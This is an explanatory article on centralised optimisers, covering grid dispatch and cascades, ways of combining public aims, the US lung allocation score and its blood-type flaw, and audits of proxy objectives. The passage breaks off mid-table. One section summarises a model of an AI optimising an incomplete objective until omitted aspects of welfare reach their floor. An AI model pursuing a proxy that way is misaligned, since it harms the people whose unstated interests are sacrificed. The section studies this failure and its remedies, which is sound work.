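# Brittleness and cascading failures in large-scale centralised optimisation systems

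## What a central optimiser does and how it can fail

A central optimiser computes one plan for many parts of a system by maximising or minimising a stated quantity. Grid operators use them to decide how much each power station should produce. Airlines use them to assign aircraft and crews to flights, and retailers use them to decide which warehouse holds which stock. The software takes in a description of the system and a forecast, searches the possible plans and returns the one with the best score.

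Electricity is a good first example because US law defines the task. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, as the Department of Energy quotes it, defines economic dispatch as running generators "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the operating limits of plants and lines. This definition contains the main parts of an optimisation problem, which are a quantity to minimise and a set of limits to respect.

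### A small dispatch problem

Suppose a city will need 300 megawatts (MW) of power over the next hour, and three sources can supply it:

- Ten small hydroelectric units outside the city can produce 250 MW between them at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Two parallel lines bring their power in, and each line can carry 100 MW.
- A gas plant inside the city can produce up to 120 MW at $50 per MWh.
- An old oil plant inside the city can produce up to 100 MW at $90 per MWh. Keeping it hot and staffed costs a further $1,000 an hour, even at zero output, and from cold it needs several hours to start.

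The decisions are the three outputs (call them h, g and o) and a yes-or-no choice, u, about keeping the oil plant running. The objective function is the formula that scores each possible plan, so that the optimiser can pick the best-scoring one. Here it is the cost of the hour:

20h + 50g + 90o + 1,000u

A constraint is a condition the plan must meet. The outputs must add up to the forecast, so h + g + o = 300. Hydro cannot exceed 200, because the lines cannot carry more. Gas cannot exceed 120. Oil cannot exceed 100 if the plant is running, and is zero if it is not.

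The cheapest plan takes 200 MW from hydro and 100 MW from gas, leaves the oil plant off, and costs $9,000. Splitting the load equally among the three sources would cost $17,000.

Real problems have the same structure but many more decisions and constraints. *Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems* (2026) describes the standard scheduling problem for generators, which includes an on-or-off decision for every plant in every period, start-up and shut-down costs, limits on how fast output can change, and a requirement that supply and demand balance at every junction of the network.

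Forecasts change, so grid operators solve the problem again throughout the day. If expected demand rises to 315 MW ten minutes later, the software runs again and raises gas to 115 MW. FERC's *RTO in America*, a plain-language guide from the US energy regulator, describes a first plan made the day before, followed by adjustments every 5 to 15 minutes as plants break down or lines fill up. Some markets plan several intervals ahead but carry out only the first. California's works this way, according to *Curtail Renewables to Enhance Flexibility* (2026), and the later intervals are advisory until the next run replaces them. The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), re-solves every five minutes. Between runs, a separate control loop adjusts plants every four seconds to hold the grid's frequency at 60 hertz, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025).

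Re-solving takes care of small errors. It cannot bring a cold oil plant into service in five minutes.

### Why the cheapest plan has little to spare

Slack is capacity, stock, time or staff beyond what the plan needs if the forecast is right. A constraint is binding when the plan sits exactly at its limit, leaving no slack. In the $9,000 plan, both lines are full. Each megawatt moved from gas to hydro saves the same $30, so the shift stops only at a limit. More generally, when costs and limits are linear and a best plan exists, at least one best plan lies at a corner where limits meet. When costs are curved, the best plan can lie away from the limits. The gas plant in the city still has 20 MW to spare because some source has to match demand exactly, but the formula has no term for spare capacity. Another 50 MW of hydro is unused but cannot reach the city.

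The oil plant is a clearer example of the mechanism. Keeping it hot would give the city 100 MW for emergencies. The objective function includes the $1,000 cost of doing this but not the benefit, so the optimiser shuts the plant down.

Whoever writes the problem can change that result with a constraint. If the plan must hold 50 MW of running capacity that can reach the city, the oil plant has to stay on and the hour costs $10,000. A penalty in the objective for each megawatt short of 50 has the same effect only if they set it high enough. The $9,000 plan is 30 MW short, so a penalty of $30 per megawatt adds $900, and leaving the plant off is still cheaper. At $40 per megawatt the penalty adds $1,200, and running the plant becomes cheaper.

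Working markets use both methods. *Eliminating Make-Whole Uplifts with a Minimum-Cost Uniform Price Adder* (2026) describes a dispatch that must hold back generating capability for forecast errors and check that the lines could carry the reserved power. ERCOT attaches a demand curve to each type of reserve, so the price rises as the reserve shrinks. Since 5 December 2025, it has chosen energy and reserves together in real time (ERCOT, 2025).

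Commercial pressure pushes the other way. BDC Magazine's *Siemens’ Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning* (2026), a company announcement, promotes software that lets utilities run their grids "closer to technical limits". Better measurement can make that safe where operators kept wide margins only because they could not see the state of their equipment, but running closer to the limits still uses up margin.

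### Three ways to fail

A central optimiser can fail under distribution shift, when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it was built or trained on. Suppose the city's forecasting model learned from ten mild summers and predicts demand of 300 MW, but a heatwave pushes demand to 340 MW. With the oil plant cold, at most 320 MW can reach customers, so no plan satisfies the constraints. Although the optimiser made no arithmetic mistake, the operator has to cut off 20 MW of demand to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding.

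A fault can also spread because the slack that would have absorbed it is gone. Suppose that, under the $9,000 plan, a tree brings down one of the two lines. All 200 MW shifts at once to the other line, which can carry only 100 MW, so its protective equipment disconnects it. The gas plant, which can supply at most 120 MW, must now meet a demand of 300 MW. Unless automatic switches cut off 180 MW of customers within seconds, the frequency collapses and the gas plant disconnects too. This is a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one makes others more likely. In *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis*, Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues (2008) count software, procedures and people as parts of the power system, as well as hardware. They add that the links between failures often stay hidden until some event exposes them. Their best-known example is a faulty protection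 relay that needlessly disconnects healthy equipment when a fault occurs nearby.

The usual defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any single component. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes this law for grid operators, who must simulate a list of possible losses and check that the remaining equipment stays within its limits after each. For the city, the strictest reading of the rule caps hydro at 100 MW, so that one line could carry all of it.

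| Plan | Hydro | Gas | Oil | Cost per hour | Spare capacity that can reach the city | Survives loss of one line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 100 | $17,000 | 120 MW | Yes |
| Cheapest | 200 | 100 | off | $9,000 | 20 MW | No |
| Cheapest with 50 MW reserve | 200 | 100 | 0 (running) | $10,000 | 120 MW | Only if gas and oil respond before the second line disconnects |
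| Cheapest under the N-1 rule | 100 | 120 | 80 | $16,200 | 120 MW | Yes |

The $10,000 and $16,200 plans have the same spare capacity, but differ in whether the city's own plants are already producing when the line fails or still have to ramp up. The European regulation lets operators count the remedial actions available to them, so the choice between the two plans can depend on a few minutes of response time.

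The N-1 rule also covers only one loss at a time. Baldick and colleagues note that checking every sequence of k failures among n components means checking roughly n^k cases. For three failures among 10,000 components, that is a trillion cases. Bialek, Ciapessoni and colleagues conclude that most historical cascades began with a combination of outages because operators generally keep their grids N-1 secure.

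The third failure occurs when the objective function leaves out something that matters, and it can happen even when all equipment works and nothing unexpected occurs. In the heatwave example, with 20 MW to cut, suppose the objective charges a flat $5,000 for every megawatt-hour not delivered. An undelivered megawatt-hour then costs the same for a warehouse as for a street where patients depend on oxygen machines at home. If the street is marginally easier to disconnect, the optimiser will cut its power each time. The $5,000 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm to people. ERCOT's rules contain a similar figure, a "value of lost load" of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which drops to $2,000 once the margins of peaking plants pass a yearly threshold. ERCOT uses it to cap certain bids and prices, rather than to choose whom to cut off.

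No alarm sounds in such a case because every part works as designed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a similar failure among employees, who can do their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production targets and compromise safety in the process.

These failures can combine. A heatwave that raises demand also reduces the power a hot line can safely carry, so the forecast fails and the margin shrinks at the same time. When parts fail together that planners assumed would fail independently, engineers call it common-cause failure. Problems can also combine on ordinary days. Baldick and colleagues point out that many blackouts happen in spring and autumn, when operators have taken equipment out for maintenance. Each outage looks acceptable alone, but together they change the flows across the network. The power cuts in Texas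 in 2021 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 each had several causes.

### Optimised, centralised and tightly coupled

Critics of such systems often treat three distinct properties as one. A plan is optimised if it scores best on some stated objective. A system is centrally controlled if one place decides for many parts. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling one of the two dimensions of risk in *Normal Accidents*. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes his definition: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items".

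Centralisation, optimisation and tight coupling can each occur without the others. A control room that gives each source an equal share by habit is centralised but does not optimise. If the owners of the hydro units and the gas plant each ran software to maximise their own profit, there would be optimisation without central control. The two parallel lines are tightly coupled whoever is in charge, because if one fails, its current automatically shifts to the other.

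Air traffic control is the best real example of central authority with loose coupling. Dulac and colleagues argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues were replying to some researchers who had cited air traffic control as proof that tightly coupled systems can run for years with very few accidents.

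Still, these properties tend to occur together. Buffers cost money, so minimising cost alone removes them. Dulac and colleagues observe that designers choose tight coupling because it often allows more functionality and efficiency. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with interactions too complex to foresee. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which itself adds complexity, and designers can also simplify or decouple. The table supports their view on a small scale. The $9,000 plan is fragile because its optimisation lacked a constraint. The $16,200 plan is just as centralised and optimised, but losing a line causes no further failures, and it costs $800 less than equal shares, which survive the same fault.

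### Why operators use them

The most obvious reason is lower cost. ERCOT expected its December 2025 change to save more than a billion dollars a year in the wholesale market, according to the announcement quoted in ENGIE Resources' *ERCOT Rolls Out RTC+B* (2025). Drake's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026) reported in March that the new design was so far bringing the expected benefits. The billion is a forecast and Drake is ERCOT's director of market design, so neither source provides an independent measurement.

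The second advantage of a central optimiser is that it can pool reserves. If two neighbouring cities each guard against the loss of their own 120 MW gas plant, they need 240 MW of reserve separately but only 120 MW if they share it. This works provided that the line between them has room and the two plants do not fail in the same hour. A single plan can also coordinate work that separate owners would get wrong, since taking a line out for repair in one region can overload a line in the next. For this reason, the European regulation requires grid operators to take part in regional coordination centres, though each operator decides whether to follow the centres' recommendations.

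### Where machine learning enters

Machine learning most often supplies the forecast. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which a neural network predicts demand from weather, calendar and past demand, and an optimiser uses the prediction to make a plan. Engineers normally train the network to make its errors small, but errors of the same size can have very different consequences. In the city, a forecast 40 MW too high wastes some fuel, while one 40 MW too low leaves customers without power. "Decision-focused" training tries to correct for this by scoring the network on the resulting plan.

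Learned models can also replace the solver. Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's physical limits. It is slow when it includes the full physics of alternating current. On one test grid in *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a conventional solver needs 24 seconds at normal load and 83 seconds when load rises by less than 10%. The paper's neural network produces its settings in milliseconds. Its cost error was 2.45% on grids it had trained on, under conditions it had not seen.

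That speed would let operators examine many more scenarios. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, says plausible scenarios can run into the billions and operators today analyse only a few. The weakness is again distribution shift. Most learned solvers, Bhan and colleagues write, need retraining when conditions leave the training range or a line outage changes the grid, which is when operators most want a quick answer. One compromise is to start a conventional solver from the learned solver's answer, which on the same test grid cut the conventional solver's iterations by a factor of about 7.5.

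Finally, software can carry out the decision itself. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI* (2026) keeps a person in the chain and presents its model as an advisory tool that gives an uncertainty range with each suggestion. In its BDC Magazine announcement, Siemens describes its platform as a foundation for "autonomous" grids. On the morning of the heatwave, an operator who reads the weather report can order the oil plant started at dawn, whatever the forecasting model predicts, but a fully automatic chain will start it only if someone has already written a rule for such a day.

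## Writing several public aims into one objective

The dispatch problem above had one aim, low cost, and everything else was a limit. Most public services have several competing aims. An ambulance service has to reach patients quickly, treat districts fairly and stay within a budget, and a plan that does better on one aim often does worse on another. Whoever writes the objective function has to decide how to combine them.

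Suppose a county can afford one new ambulance station. Its two towns, North and South, each have 100 emergency calls a month that existing crews reach too late. A station in North would reach all of North's late calls in time but none of South's, and a station in South would do the opposite. A station halfway between them would reach 45 in each town. Scoring each site by the share of each town's late calls it would reach in time, with North first, gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45).

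### Five ways to combine aims

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If North's weight is w and South's is 1 − w, the North site scores w, the South site scores 1 − w, and the halfway site scores 0.45 whatever the weights are. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, one of them is always at least 0.5, so the halfway site never wins, although no other site scores higher in both towns.

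This happens because the county must build in one place. If a crew could alternate between the towns, each town would get half the benefit on average, and (0.5, 0.5) is better than the halfway site. A plan is undominated if no other plan is at least as good on every aim and better on one. When planners can blend plans in any proportion, every undominated plan is a best plan for some set of weights. When decisions are yes-or-no, such as where to build or whether to keep an oil plant hot, there can be good compromises that are not the best plan for any set of weights.

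The argument for the weighted sum is that it counts every call once when the weights are equal. The North site reaches 100 late calls a month and the halfway site reaches 90, so choosing the halfway site to treat the towns alike leaves ten more people waiting each month. The sum will satisfy anyone who thinks only the total matters, but anyone who thinks South has a claim of its own will want another rule.

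A strict priority order ranks options by the most important aim and uses the next one only to break ties, so it needs no exchange rates. It suits aims that nobody is willing to trade, but a tiny advantage on the first aim outweighs any advantage on the second. US lung allocation had this problem until 2023. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes a list divided into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance, which hospitals had to work through in order. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one at 249 miles with a better blood match, however much sicker the more distant patient was.

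A third method turns some aims into constraints and optimises the rest. If the county requires the new station to reach at least 40% of late calls in each town, only the halfway site qualifies. Minimum guarantees are easy to debate because the people they protect can understand what the number means for them. In *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) built a tool that applies this method to lung allocation. In one demonstration, a user asked for the fewest deaths, subject to a median transport distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for children under 12. Simulated deaths fell from 1,077 to 932.

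A guaranteed minimum can be impossible to meet. If it were set at 50%, the county would have no acceptable site. The tool that Papalexopoulos and colleagues built handles unreachable targets by minimising the total relative shortfall, which indirectly reintroduces weights. A guarantee also has the weakness that exceeding the minimum does not improve a solution's score.

The county could also put the worst-served town first by choosing the site with the highest score in its worse-served town. The halfway site wins, with 0.45 against zero for the others. This rule, associated with the political philosopher John Rawls, would choose the halfway site even if it reached only one call in each town. A milder version applies a curve with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to each town's score and then adds the results. The halfway site then scores 1.34 against 1 for each of the others,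 and it wins only if it reaches more than 25 calls in each town. The choice of curve determines how much total benefit the county will give up for a more even result.

Finally, analysts can show decision-makers the undominated plans, so that nobody has to set weights before seeing the trade-offs. Papalexopoulos and colleagues plotted these trade-offs for lung allocation as a curve, with median transport distance on one axis and simulated waiting-list deaths on the other. The curve bent where closeness to the donor made up about 10% of the score. Lower weights on closeness meant longer journeys with little reduction in deaths, and higher weights meant significantly more deaths. Such a curve is easy to read when there are two aims but hard to draw when there are six, and its accuracy depends on the simulation.

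### What a ranking leaves out

The county might prefer to ask residents to rank the sites and then merge the rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and two or more people, no merging rule can satisfy all of these demands:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
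- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails on consistency. If three residents rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Awarding points by position (two for first place, one for second) fails the third demand, that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose three people rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A. B wins by 7 points to 6. If the two change their ranking to B-A-C, A wins by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

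Arrow's theorem allows for consistent group decisions in some cases, though it is often read as proof that all group decisions are arbitrary. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. It also gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters judge options along one shared line. In the county, residents of North might rank the sites North-halfway-South, residents of South the reverse, and people in between the halfway site first. Because nobody ranks the halfway site last, majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

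The theorem can apply to aims as well as to people, if each aim supplies only a ranking. "Serve North" ranks the sites North, halfway, South, and "serve South" ranks them in the reverse order. These rankings are the same whether the halfway site reaches 1, 45 or 99 calls in each town. Any rule that uses only rankings must therefore treat the three cases alike, even though any sensible planner would treat them differently.

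Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) centres on this shortage of information. He showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not remove the impossibility if nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Comparisons between people remove it, and different comparisons support different rules. Adding up benefits requires comparing gains, such as whether one more call answered in North is worth as much as one more in South. Helping the worst-off first requires comparing how well off people are.

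Calls reached in time are easy to compare in both ways. Lives and dollars are harder to compare, and so are the organ claims of a child and of someone who once donated an organ. Sen's approach makes reasonable rules possible again, but it doesn't settle which comparisons are right. A weighted objective avoids the limits of Arrow's theorem because it uses more than rankings, but whoever sets the weights has to make those comparisons.

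### When the objective omits an aim

Each of these methods assumes that the list of aims is complete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what can happen when it is not. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the objective given to a machine includes only some of them. The person's true welfare rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute also uses more of a limited resource, so once that resource is fully used, more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The machine raises the stated objective as far as it can, and the person never revises it.

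If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to improve a stated attribute and get a better score.

Their example is a system that recommends online content and affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system's objective counts only revenue and quality. The table shows one possible path, in which none of the four can fall below zero and diversity and well-being start higher than revenue and quality.

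| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Turning point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first. Because the limit applies to squared amounts, a small cut in diversity frees enough of the resource for a larger gain in revenue. After the turning point, the same trade loses more than it gains. The stated objective rises throughout, so a manager who watches only that number sees steady progress.

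The floors at zero limit the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete objective leaves welfare no higher than any chosen level, however low, provided the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this result. It holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less welfare per unit of resource as it grows and the way the attributes combine meets some technical conditions.

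Whether this result applies to a real system depends mostly on whether stated and omitted aims compete, as the model assumes. Fewer power cuts overall usually mean fewer for patients who use oxygen machines at home, even if the objective doesn't mention them. The model also assumes that the machine optimises the stated objective as far as it can. A planner who makes small changes may stay within the range where an incomplete objective helps, but the theorem doesn't show where that range ends.

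One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the stated objective is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult, because it means protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. A planner can still protect the ones it has identified. When Papalexopoulos and colleagues drew their curve, for example, they required that the disparities they tracked in transplant rates get no worse than under the existing policy.

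The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each review, the person includes the attributes that currently yield the most welfare per unit of resource. At the start of the example, these are revenue and quality, which yield 0.5, compared with 0.07 for the others. By the turning point, all four yield 0.1, and the person should stop the machine. This remedy guarantees improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the reviews and never cuts an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. Without the second condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but requires the assumptions of both.

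Economists and lawyers face a similar problem with contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already drawn this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Later work has mostly built on it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the formal version of the problem and warns that incomplete goals are especially risky in situations the designers did not consider. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an incomplete objective as a standard case of a principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose incentives differ from their own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model counts only one person's welfare, and they left combining several people's preferences to future work.

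### The US lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. On 9 March 2023, it replaced the 36 classes for lungs with a weighted sum called the composite allocation score. When a lung becomes available, software scores every compatible candidate out of 100, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. The table gives the original weights, from Miller and Alcorn, and the revised ones, from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

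| Attribute | Weight in 2023 (%) | Weight in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Earlier donation of an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

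For each attribute, a rating scale converts the candidate's details into a number from 0 to 100, which the software multiplies by the attribute's weight. A candidate rated 75.608 for urgency, for example, got 18.902 of the 25 points. The urgency scale is a curve that climbs steeply for people with only days to live. Miller and Alcorn explain that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chance for someone who can wait four days, but only 1% for someone who can wait a hundred. Like the square root in the ambulance example, the curve gives the worst-off extra priority within a weighted sum.

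#### How the committee chose the weights

OPTN's lung committee began by asking which weights would best reproduce the old rules, and closeness to the donor's hospital came out at 81%. But a weight means little without the scale it multiplies. Alcorn (2020) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that this figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that closeness counted for far less over realistic distances.

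The committee then ran an online exercise in which 196 participants, mostly transplant professionals and patients, compared attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, treats these ratings as ratios and converts them into weights. If someone rates urgency twice as important as youth, and youth three times as important as closeness, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. Unlike Arrow's rankings, the ratings record how strongly people prefer one attribute to another.

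On average, participants ranked priority for children first and closeness last. Staff of the organisations that recover organs put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Alcorn cautions that the exercise was not an opinion survey. Participants who finished in one session took eight minutes on average. The questions covered attributes in the abstract, and nobody had to say how many extra deaths they would accept for shorter journeys.

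Committee members repeated the exercise themselves. Their final answers gave 31% to children, 29% to survival on the waiting list and 6% to closeness (OPTN, 2021). The committee had put "exchange rates" on its agenda before a repeat of the exercise, to make such numbers concrete (OPTN, 2020). Miller and Alcorn give the example of asking how much more urgent an adult's case must be to rank above a child's.

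After seeing simulations of whole policies, the committee moved the weights a long way from its members' first answers. Under the weights it eventually chose, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260, while the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. An alternative that gave urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant reduced deaths on the list to 231, but a slightly larger share of its recipients died within two years of surgery (23.7% against 23.4%). The curve by Papalexopoulos and colleagues supported the 10% weight for closeness. They argue that most people find outcomes easier to debate than weights, and how far the committee moved from its first answers is some evidence for this.

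#### Blood group O

People with type O blood can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. On a single list, type O candidates therefore compete with everyone for the only lungs they can use. The simulations had predicted more transplants for them. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that type O candidates received 276 transplants in the first three months, down from 308 in the previous three, while transplants rose for every other blood group.

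The forecast was wrong because the simulator let recipients take lungs from donors of any blood type, as OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* confirms that the live matching system had the correct rule, so nobody received an incompatible organ because of the mistake. But the mistake had hidden how little the score protected type O candidates, who are the hardest to match by blood type. Blood type had a weight of 5%, but the rating scale gave type O candidates only 0.455 of those 5 points.

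On 27 September 2023, OPTN changed the scale but not the weight. Type O candidates began receiving all 5 points, type B candidates went from 0.24 to 2.24, and type A from 0.05 to 0.30. Type AB candidates, who can accept lungs from donors of any blood type, stayed at zero.

The correction helped but did not close the gap. Lyden and colleagues compared about six and a half months before and after the change, adjusting for medical condition, height and transplant centre. The type O transplant rate rose from 40% to 52% of the rate that type A candidates had before the change. They estimate that using the corrected score from the start would have given type O candidates about 58 more transplants and prevented about five of their deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at roughly 105, so the error mainly affected who died. The estimate is exploratory and rests on a before-and-after comparison, although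 restricting the comparison to the first four months of each period changed little.

Overall, the new system did well in its first year. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports a rise from 281 to 327 transplants per 100 patient-years, while removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. These figures also compare two periods, so they cannot isolate the effect of the score.

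By October 2025, the committee had two years of data under the corrected score. OPTN (2025) reports that transplant rates for every blood group were higher than under the old classes, and that deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types O and B. But type O had gained least, so the gap in transplant rates was wider than before 2023. Some type O lungs were going to people of other blood types whose need was not especially urgent. In new simulations, raising the weight on blood type narrowed the gap while total deaths and travel distance stayed about the same.

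Papalexopoulos and colleagues had found the opposite in earlier simulations, that putting more weight on biological disadvantages widened the differences between blood groups. The committee had used that result to justify a low weight for blood type. The reversal would make sense if the earlier results came from a simulator in which type O candidates could accept any donor's lungs.

Members also discussed a constraint that would keep type O lungs for type O candidates unless another patient's score passed a threshold. They noted that a large enough weight would have the same effect, much as a high enough penalty could replace the reserve requirement in the dispatch problem. The committee decided to strengthen the priority for type O.

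#### The 2026 reweighting

The next change to the score served another aim. HRSA had found that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order, a rise that coincided with the 2023 policy. In November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. The change took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that opposes it. The foundation also reports that the lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points.

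HRSA expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but concedes that it will not solve the whole problem. Compliance may also matter for type O candidates. In an analysis that the committee saw in October 2025, 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O recipients when hospitals followed the order, and 78% when they did not. But members doubted that the score was the main cause of out-of-order allocation. A representative of one organ recovery organisation said that deadlines set by families or donor hospitals had caused four of its five out-of-order cases that year.

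The public comments published by HRSA mainly object that the board acted without prior consultation or proper modelling. The most comparable figures come from the 2021 simulations, where raising the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles. That scenario took the extra five percentage points from the two survival attributes alone, and it came from the simulator with the blood-type error, so it is a rough guide at best. The board's change directly reduced type O candidates' points for blood type from 5 to about 4.7, seven months after the committee had resolved to give them more priority.

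## Checking what the objective does to people

The flaw in the lung score that affected people with type O blood was found only after they had begun to receive fewer transplants. An audit checks for such flaws before launch and at intervals afterwards. It compares what the formula counts with what the service is meant to do, separately for each group of people who depend on it.

### An audit in six steps

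Suppose the county's ambulance software now decides where crews wait between calls. Its objective is the share of calls that a crew reaches within eight minutes.

1. Name the real aim. Here it is to prevent deaths and lasting injuries.
2. Name the proxy. The eight-minute share is a fair stand-in for the aim when someone's heart has stopped, and a poor one when someone has broken a hip. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which covers hospital software, includes the question of whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.
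3. Compare the proxy and the aim by group. If North and South have the same eight-minute share but more people die waiting in South, the proxy is hiding a difference.
4. Look for people the formula cannot help. A remote farm that no crew can reach in eight minutes counts as a failure under every plan, so the optimiser gains nothing by cutting its wait from 40 minutes to 15.
5. Test small changes. If moving the target from eight minutes to nine shifts two crews from one town to the other, a round number is deciding who gets help, and the planners should be able to defend it.
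6. Provide appeal to a person with the power to change the result, and keep a record. One complaint may come from a wrong address, but 20 from the same valley suggest a fault in the formula.

Comparing groups is difficult because there are several ways to do it, and they can conflict. A score is calibrated if people with the same score later have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. It has equalised odds if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each prediction, whichever group they belong to. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a US score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the score of racial discrimination because it lacked equalised odds, and the company behind it replied that it was calibrated. Both claims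 could be true, because a score can meet both standards only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with identical rates of the outcome.

An auditor therefore has to choose the comparison that fits the decision. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use.

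### Wrong proxy: medical cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its inputs, objective function and scores, as well as the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

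The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a proxy. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the groups only on cost would have passed the software.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, above which the hospital's system put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that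 probably include trouble getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat them. The software predicted cost accurately, so its scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients, even though it never used race as an input.

To measure the effect on admissions, researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

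They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Predicted quantity | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
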